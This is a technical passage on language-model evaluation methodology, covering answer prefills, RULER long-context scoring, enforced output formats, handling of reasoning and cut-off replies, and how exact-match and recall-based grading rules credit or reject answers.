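The best-known case of a prefill raising a long-context score dates from 2023. Claude 2.1 could read 200,000 tokens, but it did badly when a tester hid an unrelated sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among essays about startups. Willison (2023) reports in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* that Anthropic repeated the test and raised the score from 27% to 98% by starting the reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:".

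Anthropic said Claude had found the sentence but was reluctant to rely on it. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* quotes the company as saying that its training data discouraged answers based on documents without enough information to justify them. An out-of-place sentence looks like poor evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes an example in which a sentence planted in a legal text declared a "National Needle Hunting Day", and Claude would not confirm the holiday.

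The jump to 98% is strong evidence that Claude could locate the sentence nearly every time, so 27% was a poor measure of retrieval. It is weaker evidence that reluctance was the only obstacle, because the prefill also prompts Claude to find one relevant sentence and copy it out before answering. Copying puts the needed fact directly before the answer, which may have helped even where Claude was willing to reply. The Decoder reports that the prefill also improved answers about sentences that did belong in their documents.

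### Prefills in multiple-choice tests

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison of prefills and instructions in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading, everyday and moral judgement, science, mathematics and logic. In every condition, they scored each option letter by its probability of being the first token of the reply.

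They describe two ways this method can go wrong. In first-token misalignment, the most probable first token isn't an option letter, because the model is about to write something like "I believe the answer is A". The harness then ranks letters the model was not going to write at that point. In first-token misinterpretation, the first token is a valid letter but doesn't express a choice. For example, a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" is scored as A.

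Each model was tested in three conditions. The plain condition had only the question and the options. The instruction condition added "Please answer only with" followed by the option letters. The prefill condition began the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ". The table gives the mean change from the plain condition in points and the accuracy on MMLU in percent. The mean change for the instruction condition was calculated from the published scores.

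| Model | Mean change, instruction | Mean change, prefill | MMLU, plain | MMLU, instruction | MMLU, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.8 | +6.0 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | −1.2 | +2.4 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Gemma-7B | +8.0 | +14.9 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +23.1 | +25.9 | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | −4.0 | +3.4 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.0 | +1.8 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 63.9 |
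| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −4.1 | +3.0 | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | +3.7 | +7.3 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 |

The prefill raised the mean score of every model, while the instruction lowered it for half of them. Gemma-2-9B changed most, and on MMLU it rose from last of the eight models in the plain condition to second with the prefill. The instruction alone produced 36.3 of the 38.2 points gained with the prefill, so this model needed some indication of the expected answer form, but not necessarily a prefill.

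The instruction cut six models' scores on the easy part of the ARC science test by 11 to 30 points, far more than on most other benchmarks, but left every model's score on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, within a tenth of a point of its plain score. These results are odd, and something specific to those benchmarks may have interfered with the instruction. Even without the easy ARC questions, though, the instruction lowers the mean score for Zephyr and both Mistral models.

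The prefill lowered accuracy in seven of the 112 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of these losses were small, but Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions. The instruction lowered its score there by almost as much, to 65.7%. Qwen-2-7B lost 2.2 points on questions about time, and Zephyr lost 2.2 points on elementary science.

Cappelletti and colleagues also measured how often misalignment occurs by checking the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. In the plain condition, both Gemma models always ranked "The" first, rather than an option letter, on four benchmarks. Llama ranked a letter first on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, and the prefill raised this to 99.3%. Yet Llama's ordinary MMLU score rose by only 5.3 points. The letters' relative probabilities were already informative when another token ranked first, so frequent misalignment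 doesn't always mean a large loss of accuracy.

A prefill doesn't always make a model begin its reply with an answer letter. Phi-4 did so on 41.2% of MMLU questions with the prefill, up from 10.7% without it. On Social IQa, a test about social situations, the prefill reduced how often Ministral began with a letter from 94.3% to 71.5%. If a harness had graded the first generated token instead of comparing only the letters, Ministral's accuracy would have dropped from 71.9% to 56.7%.

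The evidence on misinterpretation is less direct. Cappelletti and colleagues counted how many different tokens came second after a valid letter, reasoning that a letter meant as an answer would be followed by something predictable, such as a full stop. For Llama on MMLU, their figures imply a fall from about 42 different tokens to five. The fall is consistent with their reasoning, but it doesn't show how often "A" was an article rather than an answer.

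The experiment's prefill ends in a space, which *Mind the Gap* found to lower accuracy, so the gains might have been larger without it. The tables also probably swap Zephyr's and Phi-4's entries for the RACE reading test and two other benchmarks. In a check with ten different prefills, Zephyr averaged 73.4% on RACE with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but the main table gives it 87.3% with the default wording, which was one of the ten. Phi-4 shows the opposite pattern, with an average of 87.2% and a default score of 73.4%. The other two benchmarks show the same mismatch. Correcting the swap would change the two models' mean gains by less than a point and would not alter the overall finding.

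### Does a prefix only remove formatting noise?

Testers who use prefixes usually assume that the higher score is the more accurate one. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A model either can or cannot answer a question, and a few words at the start of the reply don't change that.
2. Without a prefix, the score also depends on how the model tends to open its replies.
3. The prefix contains no information that helps with the question.
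4. The prefixed reply expresses an answer that the model would also have given in its own words.

If all four hold, a prefix lowers r, the share of correct replies that the scoring rule rejects, and leaves c, the true share of correct replies, unchanged. Gemma-2-9B's results on MMLU fit this well. An instruction and a prefill work in different ways, and neither added any information about the subject matter, yet both raised the model's score to more than twice its plain score, and the two results were within two points of each other.

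If the argument is right, the exact wording of the prefix should also hardly matter, as long as it leads to an answer. The ten-prefill check by Cappelletti and colleagues confirms this for MMLU, where the standard deviation across wordings was below one point for every model. On Moral Stories, however, it was between 2.8 and 9.0 points. Gemma-7B averaged 70.4% there, 6.1 points above its score with the default wording. On such questions, the prefix seems to affect which option the model chooses as well as how it states its answer.

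The third premise fails when the prefix contains a hint. RULER's variable-tracking prefix gives the number of items to find, and the Claude 2.1 prefill suggests where the answer lies and how to retrieve it. The comparison isn't obviously unfair if every model receives the hint, but the hint changes the task. A RULER score on variable tracking measures how well a model finds five variables when it is told that there are five. Testers can keep hints out of the prefix by putting the information in the question, as RULER does for its two word-frequency tasks, or by omitting it entirely.

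The first premise doesn't hold for reasoning tasks. A model that can't solve a problem in a single token can often solve it by writing out the steps, so a prefix that forces an immediate answer can keep the model from using the ability the test is meant to measure. The 61-point gain that Kojima and colleagues got from reasoning on MultiArith shows how large this loss can be. Cappelletti and colleagues found a smaller effect. When they let models answer freely and had Llama-3.1-70B match each reply to an option, the results were about level with prefilled scoring on most benchmarks but noticeably better on MathQA and the harder ARC questions. The advantage on MathQA was less consistent with a different grading model.

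The remedy is to place the prefix after the reasoning, as Kojima and colleagues did. This takes a second call to the model, and it doesn't work with every reasoning model. For example, Claude did not accept prefills when its extended reasoning mode was on, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation.

Forced guesses are a problem for the fourth premise. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of four-option questions by answering 60% of them correctly and replying "I don't know" to the rest. A prefill that makes it choose a letter every time would raise its expected score to 60% + 40% × 0.25 = 70%, and the extra ten points would come from lucky guesses. The two scores measure different things, whether or not a test should force an answer from a model that would otherwise abstain.

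This objection doesn't apply to the main results of Cappelletti and colleagues, because their plain condition also took the most probable letter, so a model could never abstain. It matters little for RULER's simplest task, where a random seven-digit guess would be right about once in nine million tries. It matters more when RULER hides three decoy numbers along with the right one. A model that finds all four but can't tell which one answers the question would be right a quarter of the time if the prefix made it choose.

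A tester can tell these effects apart by running the same questions with and without the prefix and reading both replies wherever the grade changed from wrong to right. If the unprefixed reply already contained the correct answer but the scoring rule missed it, the prefix removed scoring noise. If the unprefixed reply contained a refusal, an "I don't know" or a different answer, the prefix changed what the model answered, and better grading of the original replies would not have produced the same gain.

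## Getting a gradable answer when no prefix can be used

A prefill that opens the answer makes a reasoning model skip its reasoning. Placing the prefill after the reasoning would avoid this, but some commercial services no longer let testers write any part of the reply.

### Where prefills still work

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company dropped prefill support with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, return an error if a request contains a prefill or a setting that turns reasoning off. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also reject any change to temperature, the setting used to request greedy decoding, so testers can't follow RULER's original procedure on these models even if they leave out the prefix.

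Reasoning is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 too, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. That model also rejects forced tool use, which gave testers another way to get a number as the reply: they defined a function that takes a number and required the model to call it. A tester can still offer the function, but the model may answer in ordinary text instead. Anthropic points developers to structured outputs, which hold the reply to a format they define.

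With an open-weight model, the tester can run the software and still prefill the answer by sending one finished string through a text-completion interface. The serving software may also enforce a format. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, can restrict a reply to anything from a short list of choices to a full data format (Red Hat, 2025). OpenAI and Google also offer enforced formats in their commercial interfaces.

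### RULER with and without its prefix

NVIDIA's *Long-context* page describes three modes for running RULER, the benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, in the NeMo-Skills harness. The "default" mode, for models that don't reason first, starts the reply with the answer prefix, as in the original paper. The "base" mode does the same for base models. The "chat" mode leaves the prefix out and accepts chat models with or without reasoning. Another NVIDIA evaluation tool lists RULER twice at every length from 4K to 1M tokens, once for chat interfaces and once for text completion.

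Scores from "default" and "chat" are not directly comparable. The prefix in "default" discourages refusals and gives a hint on variable tracking, but only "chat" allows reasoning. These differences favour different modes, so adding a fixed number of points to one mode's scores can't correct for them.

NVIDIA does not report scores for any single model in both modes. The nearest figures come from RULER2, a newer version of the benchmark, and compare models with and without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 91.4 with reasoning and 88.0 without it, over lengths from 8K to 131K tokens. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 5.6 points higher than the ordinary version at 8K but 2.5 points lower at 131K. The two Qwen versions are separately trained models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, if switching modes has a similar effect, it could change how steeply a model's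 scores appear to fall as the input grows.

### Asking for a fixed closing phrase

The simplest substitute is an instruction such as "End your reply with 'The answer is' and the number." The model can reason freely first, and the harness extracts whatever follows the last use of the phrase, because a model may write "so the answer is 12345" halfway through its reasoning and then give a different answer.

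This works on any service, but the model may not follow the instruction exactly. In one set of replies, a pattern that required four letters immediately after "answer is" missed the correct answers "The answer is AAA R." and "The final answer is: YOOI".

A request for a machine-readable format can fail far more often. The format is usually JSON, a text format that puts named fields in braces, as in {"reason": "…", "answer": 12345}. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B for JSON on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only 0.2% of its replies could be parsed, and it scored 0%. When the software enforced the format and allowed only whole numbers as answers, the same model scored 86.7%.

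The 0% is due more to the parser than to the model. In two common failures, the model wrote valid JSON but either put it inside a code fence (the backticks that chat models put around code) or gave it after ordinary written reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues count both as failures because the prompt asked for JSON alone, though they concede that this may seem harsh. A harness that looked for the JSON inside the reply would have recovered many of these answers.

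### Enforcing a format during generation

An output schema is a formal description of the permitted replies, for example "one field called answer, containing a whole number". To enforce it, the software works out at each step which tokens could continue a valid reply, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest. If Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, each permitted token's new probability is

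p_new(yₜ) = p(yₜ) / Zₜ

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.50 and the four option letters a combined 0.40, of which "B" has 0.20. A schema that permits only the letters removes "The" and raises "B" to 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50.

For an answer of several tokens, the divisor is the product of the Zₜ for those tokens. This product is never above 1, so enforcement cannot make the correct answer less probable. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for cases where the schema permits the correct answer and the reasoning before it is the same. Under these conditions, if greedy decoding would give the correct answer without enforcement, it also does so with enforcement, because a permitted token that was the most probable remains so when other tokens are removed.

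A schema that accepts only a number prevents the model from abstaining and so forces it to guess, as a prefill can. A schema can also interfere with the model's reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reason field in every reply on one task, so it answered before explaining.

Leaving out the reason field can be worse. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 hard competition mathematics problems. It scored 56.3% in free text, 58.7% with a JSON format that had a reasoning field, and 17.0% with one that had only an answer field. Three other models' scores changed by about five points or less with the answer-only format, perhaps because Fan requested it in the prompt without enforcing it, so they could still reason before the JSON. Forced tool use left less room for this, and GPT-4o-mini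 scored 10% that way, compared with 60% in free text.

A schema can also contain a hint. In a task that asks for the last letters of four names, Nguyen and colleagues first let Llama 3 8B reason freely and then enforced JSON for the answer. Enforcing JSON alone left its score at 53.6%, and also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In a similar case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a, a but answered "oya", and the four-letter rule changed this to "oyaa". Because the rule corrected a wrong answer, part of the gain is help from the tester, much like the "5 variables" in RULER's prefix.

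Enforcing a format guarantees a valid reply, which can hide a failure. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) enforced XML, which puts content between named tags, on GPT-5.4-nano, and its score on competition mathematics fell by 59 points. Many of its answer fields held placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With enforced JSON, its score rose by 2 points, so the drop was specific to XML. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the general danger for small models as "wrong answer, valid schema". A harness that monitors only the share of replies it can parse would miss such failures.

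### Asking for the answer in a second call

Another option is to send the model's free-text reply back to it and ask only for the final answer in the required form. Kojima and colleagues did this with a prefix in the second call, but an instruction or a schema can replace the prefix.

The method can recover many answers that ordinary text extraction misses. Nguyen and colleagues used a larger Qwen model for the second call and scored Qwen3.5-2B at 62.9% on the last-letter task, compared with 22.4% for ordinary extraction. With four solved examples in the prompt, the scores were 60.1% and 58.7%. The examples narrowed the gap mainly by raising the ordinary extraction score, which suggests that the score had been low because answers were in the wrong form.

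The second call may do some of the solving. Lee and colleagues found that five of six open-weight models scored 1 to 8 points higher on graduate-level science questions after a second call than in free text. Reformatting alone shouldn't improve an answer, but their second prompt repeated the task, so the models could have changed their answers. Some of the gain may also come from free-text answers that the harness had missed. A tester can limit the problem by leaving the question out of the second prompt and checking a sample of extracted answers against the original replies. If a stronger model does the extraction, the score may partly reflect that model's ability. The second call also roughly doubles the number of tokens.

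A single call can give much the same result. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and only then enforce a format. The trigger can be the token that would normally end the model's reply. This serves the same purpose as a prefix placed after the reasoning, but the tester needs control over how the software picks tokens, which in practice means running an open model.

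### Removing the reasoning before scoring

The harness has to separate the final answer from the reasoning. Open models usually write their reasoning between two markers, and the harness deletes everything up to the closing one. Commercial services may return the reasoning in a separate part of the reply. A Claude Opus 5.5 reply can begin with one or more reasoning blocks whose text is empty by default, so Anthropic tells developers to select blocks by type, not position. A harness that always reads the first block would record an empty answer and score it as wrong.

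If the reasoning stays in the graded output, the harness can give credit for an answer the model never gave. In the RULER task with one correct number and three decoys, for example, a model may list all four numbers while it reasons and then choose a decoy. A rule that looks for the correct number anywhere in the output would count this reply as right. This error is more likely for models that reason at length, so it also distorts comparisons between models.

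If the model runs out of tokens while it is still reasoning, the closing marker never appears. A filter that removes reasoning only when it finds both markers then leaves all of it in place, and the scoring rule searches it for an answer. It is better to delete everything after the opening marker, which leaves nothing to grade, since the model didn't give a final answer. The tester should count these replies separately from wrong answers.

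### Replies cut off by the token limit

Reasoning counts towards the token limit, so a tight limit can cut a model off before it answers, as happened in the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues. Fan measured this with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on the same kind of mathematics problems. The JSON format in Fan's test asked for the known values, an approach, worked steps with checks, and an answer.

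| Format and token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON, 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON, 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON, 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

Raising the length limit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points Haiku lost, so most of the apparent damage to its mathematics came from replies being cut off. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points with the same JSON format even though none of its replies were cut off, and a higher limit raised its score by only about two points.

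Fan reports that extraction never failed in these tests, but this is weak evidence that the grading was sound. When a reply had no answer field, the program took its last number, and almost any unfinished mathematics contains a number. A cut-off reply thus counted as a wrong answer rather than a missing one. However, four of the 49 cut-off replies from Haiku were marked correct, possibly because the last number before the cut happened to be right.

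Testers can detect most such cases from the stop reason, a label on each reply that records why generation ended. The stop reason also identifies some refusals. When a safety filter blocks a request to Opus 5.5, Anthropic's service returns a technically successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a harness that checks only for errors would grade the refusal as an answer. Since May 2026, Anthropic has also reported how many output tokens went to reasoning, so testers can see whether reasoning used up the limit.

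### Do strict formats lower accuracy?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether asking for a strict format makes models worse at the task itself. If it does, prefix substitutes that rely on a format lower c, the true share of correct replies, as well as changing how many correct replies the harness recognises.

Tam and colleagues started the argument. They tested five models that are now old and used another model to extract the answers. Scores on reasoning tasks usually fell as the format became stricter, while scores on classification tasks often rose. The table shows their results on GSM8K when they asked for JSON in the prompt, with and without specifying the fields. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of JSON replies with parsing errors.

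| Model | Free text | JSON, no fields specified | JSON, fields specified | Parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses. This conclusion holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, but it is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, whose losses of 63 and 26 points are close to their parsing error rates. Those two models may have lost most of those points on correct answers in broken JSON.

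*Say What You Mean* is a reply by Kurt for .txt, a company that develops software for enforced formats. He mainly objected that the prompts didn't match. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" without specifying JSON, the fields or any tool. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and enforced formats scored higher on all three, by 1, 4 and 3 points. These gains are small (4 points on the last-letter task is six questions out of 150), and his schema for that task specified a four-letter answer. The results are therefore poor evidence that enforced formats help, though they are good evidence against a large loss.

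He also regraded one set of recorded free-text replies from the original study. They scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the study's own extractor model, and 61% with looser patterns that he wrote after reading the replies. The choice of extractor changed the free-text baseline by more than the size of most of the disputed effects.

Later experiments measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested ten models with four formats on mathematics, science and logic, and used lenient extraction or a model grader so that broken formatting would not count as a wrong answer. The six open-weight models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from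 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate. Replies in a strict format were usually shorter, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. Letting the models reason first removed most of the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement matched or beat the same prompt without enforcement in nearly all their tests, which seems to be the opposite result. But they counted unparseable replies as wrong, and their schemas often included facts about the answer, such as its length. Enforcement helps under those rules because it lowers r, the share of correct replies that the harness rejects. Both studies found that reasoning inside JSON tends to be worse than reasoning in free text. When Nguyen and colleagues enforced both format and answer type on GSM8K, free reasoning before the JSON scored up to 12 points higher than reasoning inside it.

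Newer commercial models seem less affected. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost nothing on average when the prompt only asked for a format. Fan measured a 36-point loss for the same Haiku model, but with a far more elaborate format and a token limit that cut off half the replies. With a simple format that had one reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3% in Fan's tests, slightly above its free-text score.

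It is less certain whether elaborate formats hurt strong models. Fan reports no loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but two later runs of one condition gave 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Fan attributes this to changes in Anthropic's service, which nobody outside the company can check. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, but the difference could be due to chance.

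On this evidence, adding a short answer field after free reasoning reduces accuracy only slightly, but requiring a long list of fields is risky. A tester who needs the longer format can collect it in a second call, after the model has given its answer.

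## Exact match and recall-based matching

After removing any reasoning from the reply, the harness compares the rest with the reference answer. Most tests with short answers use a string rule, which takes almost no compute and always gives the same reply the same grade. String rules differ in how much extra text they allow and in how they handle questions with several reference strings.

### The rules as formulas

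Let y be the reply and r₁ to rₖ the reference strings. Exact match compares whole strings, character by character:

exact match = 1 if y = rᵢ for some i, otherwise 0

Harnesses that clean up both strings before comparing them often use a procedure from SQuAD, one of the two reading tests that RULER borrows questions from. It lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduces runs of spaces to one. If n(y) is the cleaned reply, the condition becomes n(y) = n(rᵢ).

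Clean-up can itself cause errors. The code of llmp, a Python package for working with language models, deletes punctuation without leaving a space, which turns "1.5" into "15". It also treats the multiple-choice answer "A" as an article and deletes it, so an empty reply would match. According to the documentation of another Python package, micm-nlp (*micm_nlp.evals.metrics.string_f1.string_f1*), the clean-up recipe removes only English articles, so scores in other languages are not comparable with published English ones.

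Token-level rules give partial credit. A token here is a word or number that remains after clean-up, not an entry in the model's vocabulary. If the reply has |y| tokens, the reference has |r|, and they share m, then

precision = m / |y|

recall = m / |r|

F1 = 2m / (|y| + |r|)

Precision falls when the reply contains extra words, recall falls when it leaves out part of the reference, and F1 combines the two. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about where the band One Direction comes from. The reference is "London, England" and the reply begins "One Direction are from London, England". Exact match gives that sentence 0. Two of its six tokens are in the reference, so precision is 2/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5.

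The last two rules search for each complete reference string inside the reply. Write [rᵢ in y] for 1 if the string occurs anywhere in the reply and 0 if it doesn't:

any reference string appears = the largest of [r₁ in y], …, [rₖ in y]

share of reference strings that appear = ([r₁ in y] + … + [rₖ in y]) / k

Both are forms of recall-based matching, since extra text never lowers the score, but their scores can differ from token recall. If the reference is "John Kennedy", the reply "John F Kennedy" has a token recall of 1, but a string search finds no match because of the "F". If the reference is "Bank of England", the wrong reply "Bank of Scotland" has a token recall of 2/3, while a string search correctly scores it 0.

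### How RULER scores a reply

Hsieh and colleagues give no formula for recall-based accuracy, but RULER's code contains two scoring functions, one for each kind of string search. The code also sets a maximum reply length for each task.

| Tasks | Rule | Maximum reply, in model tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Eight retrieval tasks | Share of reference strings | 128 |
| Variable tracking | Share of reference strings | 30 |
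| Most common words in a list | Share of reference strings | 120 |
| Most frequent coded words | Share of reference strings | 50 |
| Two reading tasks | Any reference string | 32 |

The functions' names are misleading. "string_match_all" gives partial credit when only some of the strings match, while "string_match_part" gives full credit for a single match. Both ignore case but not punctuation, so a model that copied 1234567 from the text as "1,234,567" would get no credit.

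The two rules differ because the reference strings play different roles. In a reading task, they are alternative wordings of one answer, so matching any one of them is enough. In the other tasks, each string is a separate item that the model has to find. If there is only one reference string, as in the magic number question, the two rules give the same result.

Partial credit makes long lists look easier than an all-or-nothing rule would. Suppose a model finds each of four numbers with probability 0.9, independently. Its expected score is 90%, but it returns the complete set only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. For a list of ten words, the figures are 90% and 35%. Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B lost about 15 points when the number of items to retrieve rose from one to eight. Under a rule that required the complete set, the loss would have been at least as large.

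### Six replies under every rule

Some RULER questions ask for four numbers at once. Suppose that the correct numbers are 12345, 54321, 67890 and 24680. For exact match and the token rules, the reference is the single string "12345, 54321, 67890, 24680". For the two search rules, it is four separate strings. The six replies are:

1. Bare list: "12345, 54321, 67890, 24680."
2. Full sentence: "The special magic numbers for long-context are 12345, 54321, 67890 and 24680."
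3. Three of four: "12345, 54321, 67890"
4. All four with six wrong numbers: a list of ten numbers and nothing else.
5. Refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with hidden numbers."
6. Denial: "The numbers are not 12345, 54321, 67890 or 24680."

| Reply | Exact match | Exact match after clean-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Any string | Share of strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
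| Full sentence | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Three of four | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All four with six wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denial | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Plain exact match rejects the bare list because it ends with a full stop. Exact match after clean-up accepts it because clean-up removes the full stop. Both forms reject the full sentence, and both would reject the bare list if its numbers were in a different order, even though the question doesn't ask for any order. The other rules ignore order.

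The full sentence loses precision because seven of its eleven cleaned tokens are ordinary words. This lowers its F1 too, though by less, and it scores below both the list with six wrong numbers and the denial, even though it is correct. The denial scores higher because it is shorter. F1 penalizes extra tokens the same way whether they come from a harmless introduction or a wrong answer.

The any-string rule gives full credit to the reply with three of the four numbers. That would be right if the numbers were alternative answers, but it is wrong when the question asks for all of them. The share rule gives the reply 0.75.

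The list of ten gets full marks from both search rules and from token recall, none of which penalizes the six wrong numbers. The denial gets full marks because the rules check only whether the numbers are present, not what the sentence says about them. RULER uses the share rule for this kind of question, so it would score both replies at 100%, higher than the honest but incomplete reply with three numbers.

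All seven rules give the refusal zero, though it may not deserve the same grade as a wrong answer. Only exact match after clean-up accepts the bare list and rejects the denial, but it also rejects the full sentence.

### What recall-based matching wrongly credits

Short reference strings can turn up inside longer words and numbers. In the variable-tracking example printed in the RULER paper, one of the answers is X1, which a plain search would also find in X12. Such false matches are very unlikely in the real retrieval tasks, which use seven-digit numbers. They are more likely in the reading tasks, because one of the two sources, HotpotQA, includes yes-or-no questions. If the reference is "no", the replies "Yes, both are in North America" and "I don't know" both get full credit, because "North" and "know" contain "no". Requiring a space, punctuation mark or end of text on both sides of the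 match would prevent these errors.

Requiring the answer to appear as a separate word wouldn't help with negated answers, since "It was not Paris but Lyon" still contains "Paris" as a word. It also wouldn't help when a reply gives the right answer and then withdraws it. Only a grader that considers the meaning of the reply can catch these errors reliably.

Lists of candidates are a more serious problem because the search rule rewards a model for not choosing. If a text contains N plausible numbers, one of which is correct, and the model lists m of them at random, its expected score is m/N. With RULER's three decoys, a model that lists all four numbers gets 100%.

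One alternative rule collects every number in the reply and gives credit for the share that are correct. A random list of m of the N possible numbers then contains the right one with probability m/N and earns 1/m when it does, so the expected score is 1/N however long the list is. However, the rule also counts harmless numbers, so a correct reply such as "I found 1 number: 12345" would earn only half credit.

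Models can also earn credit by copying the source text. Hsieh and colleagues observed that Yi-34B copied more as the input grew. On the common-words task at 128K tokens, it copied over 80% of its output from the worked example at the start of the prompt. This copying probably added little to its score, since the copied words answered the example, not the question.

Copying would produce a much higher score on the task with coded words, where the model has to name the three most frequent ones. Hsieh and colleagues give the frequency of the word with rank k as k^−α / ζ(α), where ζ is the zeta function, and their example sets α to 2. They replace the top-ranked word with filler, so the three correct words make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the text. If a word has frequency f, the probability that a copied stretch of 20 items contains it is about 1 − (1 − f)²⁰. This gives 96%, 75% and 54% for the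 three words, so a model that copied any such stretch would score about 75% on average without counting anything. This may rarely happen in practice, because Hsieh and colleagues saw less copying on this task than on the common-words task, and RULER's answer prefix also makes copying less likely. But a tester who sees a score near 75% on this task should read some replies before concluding that the model can count.

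Repeated answers don't raise the score, because the share rule counts each reference string once. Yi often returned the same number several times when it should have returned several different ones, and the rule correctly scored this as incomplete.

### Length limits and search windows

A maximum reply length limits how many candidates a model can list and how much text it can copy. In Llama 3's tokenizer, a seven-digit number takes three tokens, and the comma and space after it take two more. RULER's 128-token limit therefore allows about 25 numbers. Llama 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the same limit allows only about 14, making it stricter for some models than for others.

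The protection from the limit on output length depends on the number of decoys. In RULER's hardest retrieval setting, decoy sentences fill the whole text, and at 128K tokens there are thousands of them, so listing 25 numbers at random would score less than 1%. With only three decoys, a model can easily list every candidate, and the limit gives no protection. The reading tasks allow 32 tokens, about one sentence, so a model can't copy out a whole paragraph that happens to contain the answer.

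A search window has a similar effect at the grading stage. The harness lets the model write a longer reply but searches only part of it for the answer, such as the first 50 tokens. With greedy decoding, a 50-token window at the start gives the same score as a 50-token limit, because the limit doesn't change the tokens that come before it. Unlike a limit, a window lets a tester try several sizes on saved replies without running the model again.

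A window that is too short rejects correct replies that begin with an introduction. In Llama 3's tokenizer, a bare list of four seven-digit numbers takes 18 tokens, and an introduction that repeats RULER's question adds roughly 15. A 20-token window would therefore accept the bare list but cut off the reply with an introduction after its first number. A 50-token window accepts both, but it also has room for a bare list of ten numbers, which takes 48 tokens. No window size can exclude every list of guesses while still accepting every correct reply that has an introduction.

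The vitals package, part of the tidyverse family of tools for the programming language R, looks for the target answer at the end of the reply by default, but the tester can have it check the beginning or the whole reply instead. The default suits models that explain before they answer. If the target is "12345", though, it rejects "12345 is the number you want" and would accept "The number is not 12345".

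RULER's output limits depend on its answer prefix. Thirty tokens are barely enough for five variable names even when the prefix supplies the introduction. If a tester drops the prefix, as in NVIDIA's "chat" mode, a model may reach the limit before it names anything, and a reasoning model almost certainly will. NVIDIA's packaged version of RULER lets testers set their own maximum reply length. A higher limit prevents cut-off replies but gives the model more room to list candidate answers, so a tester who raises it should search only the final answer, with a window if necessary.

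### What exact match wrongly rejects

Adlakha and colleagues studied how often exact match fails on wordy replies. They gave four instruction-tuned models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) questions from three test sets, along with Wikipedia passages. The prompt ended with "Answer:" but didn't ask for a short reply. Graduate students checked 1,200 replies to questions whose passages included the one with the answer, and judged 961 correct.

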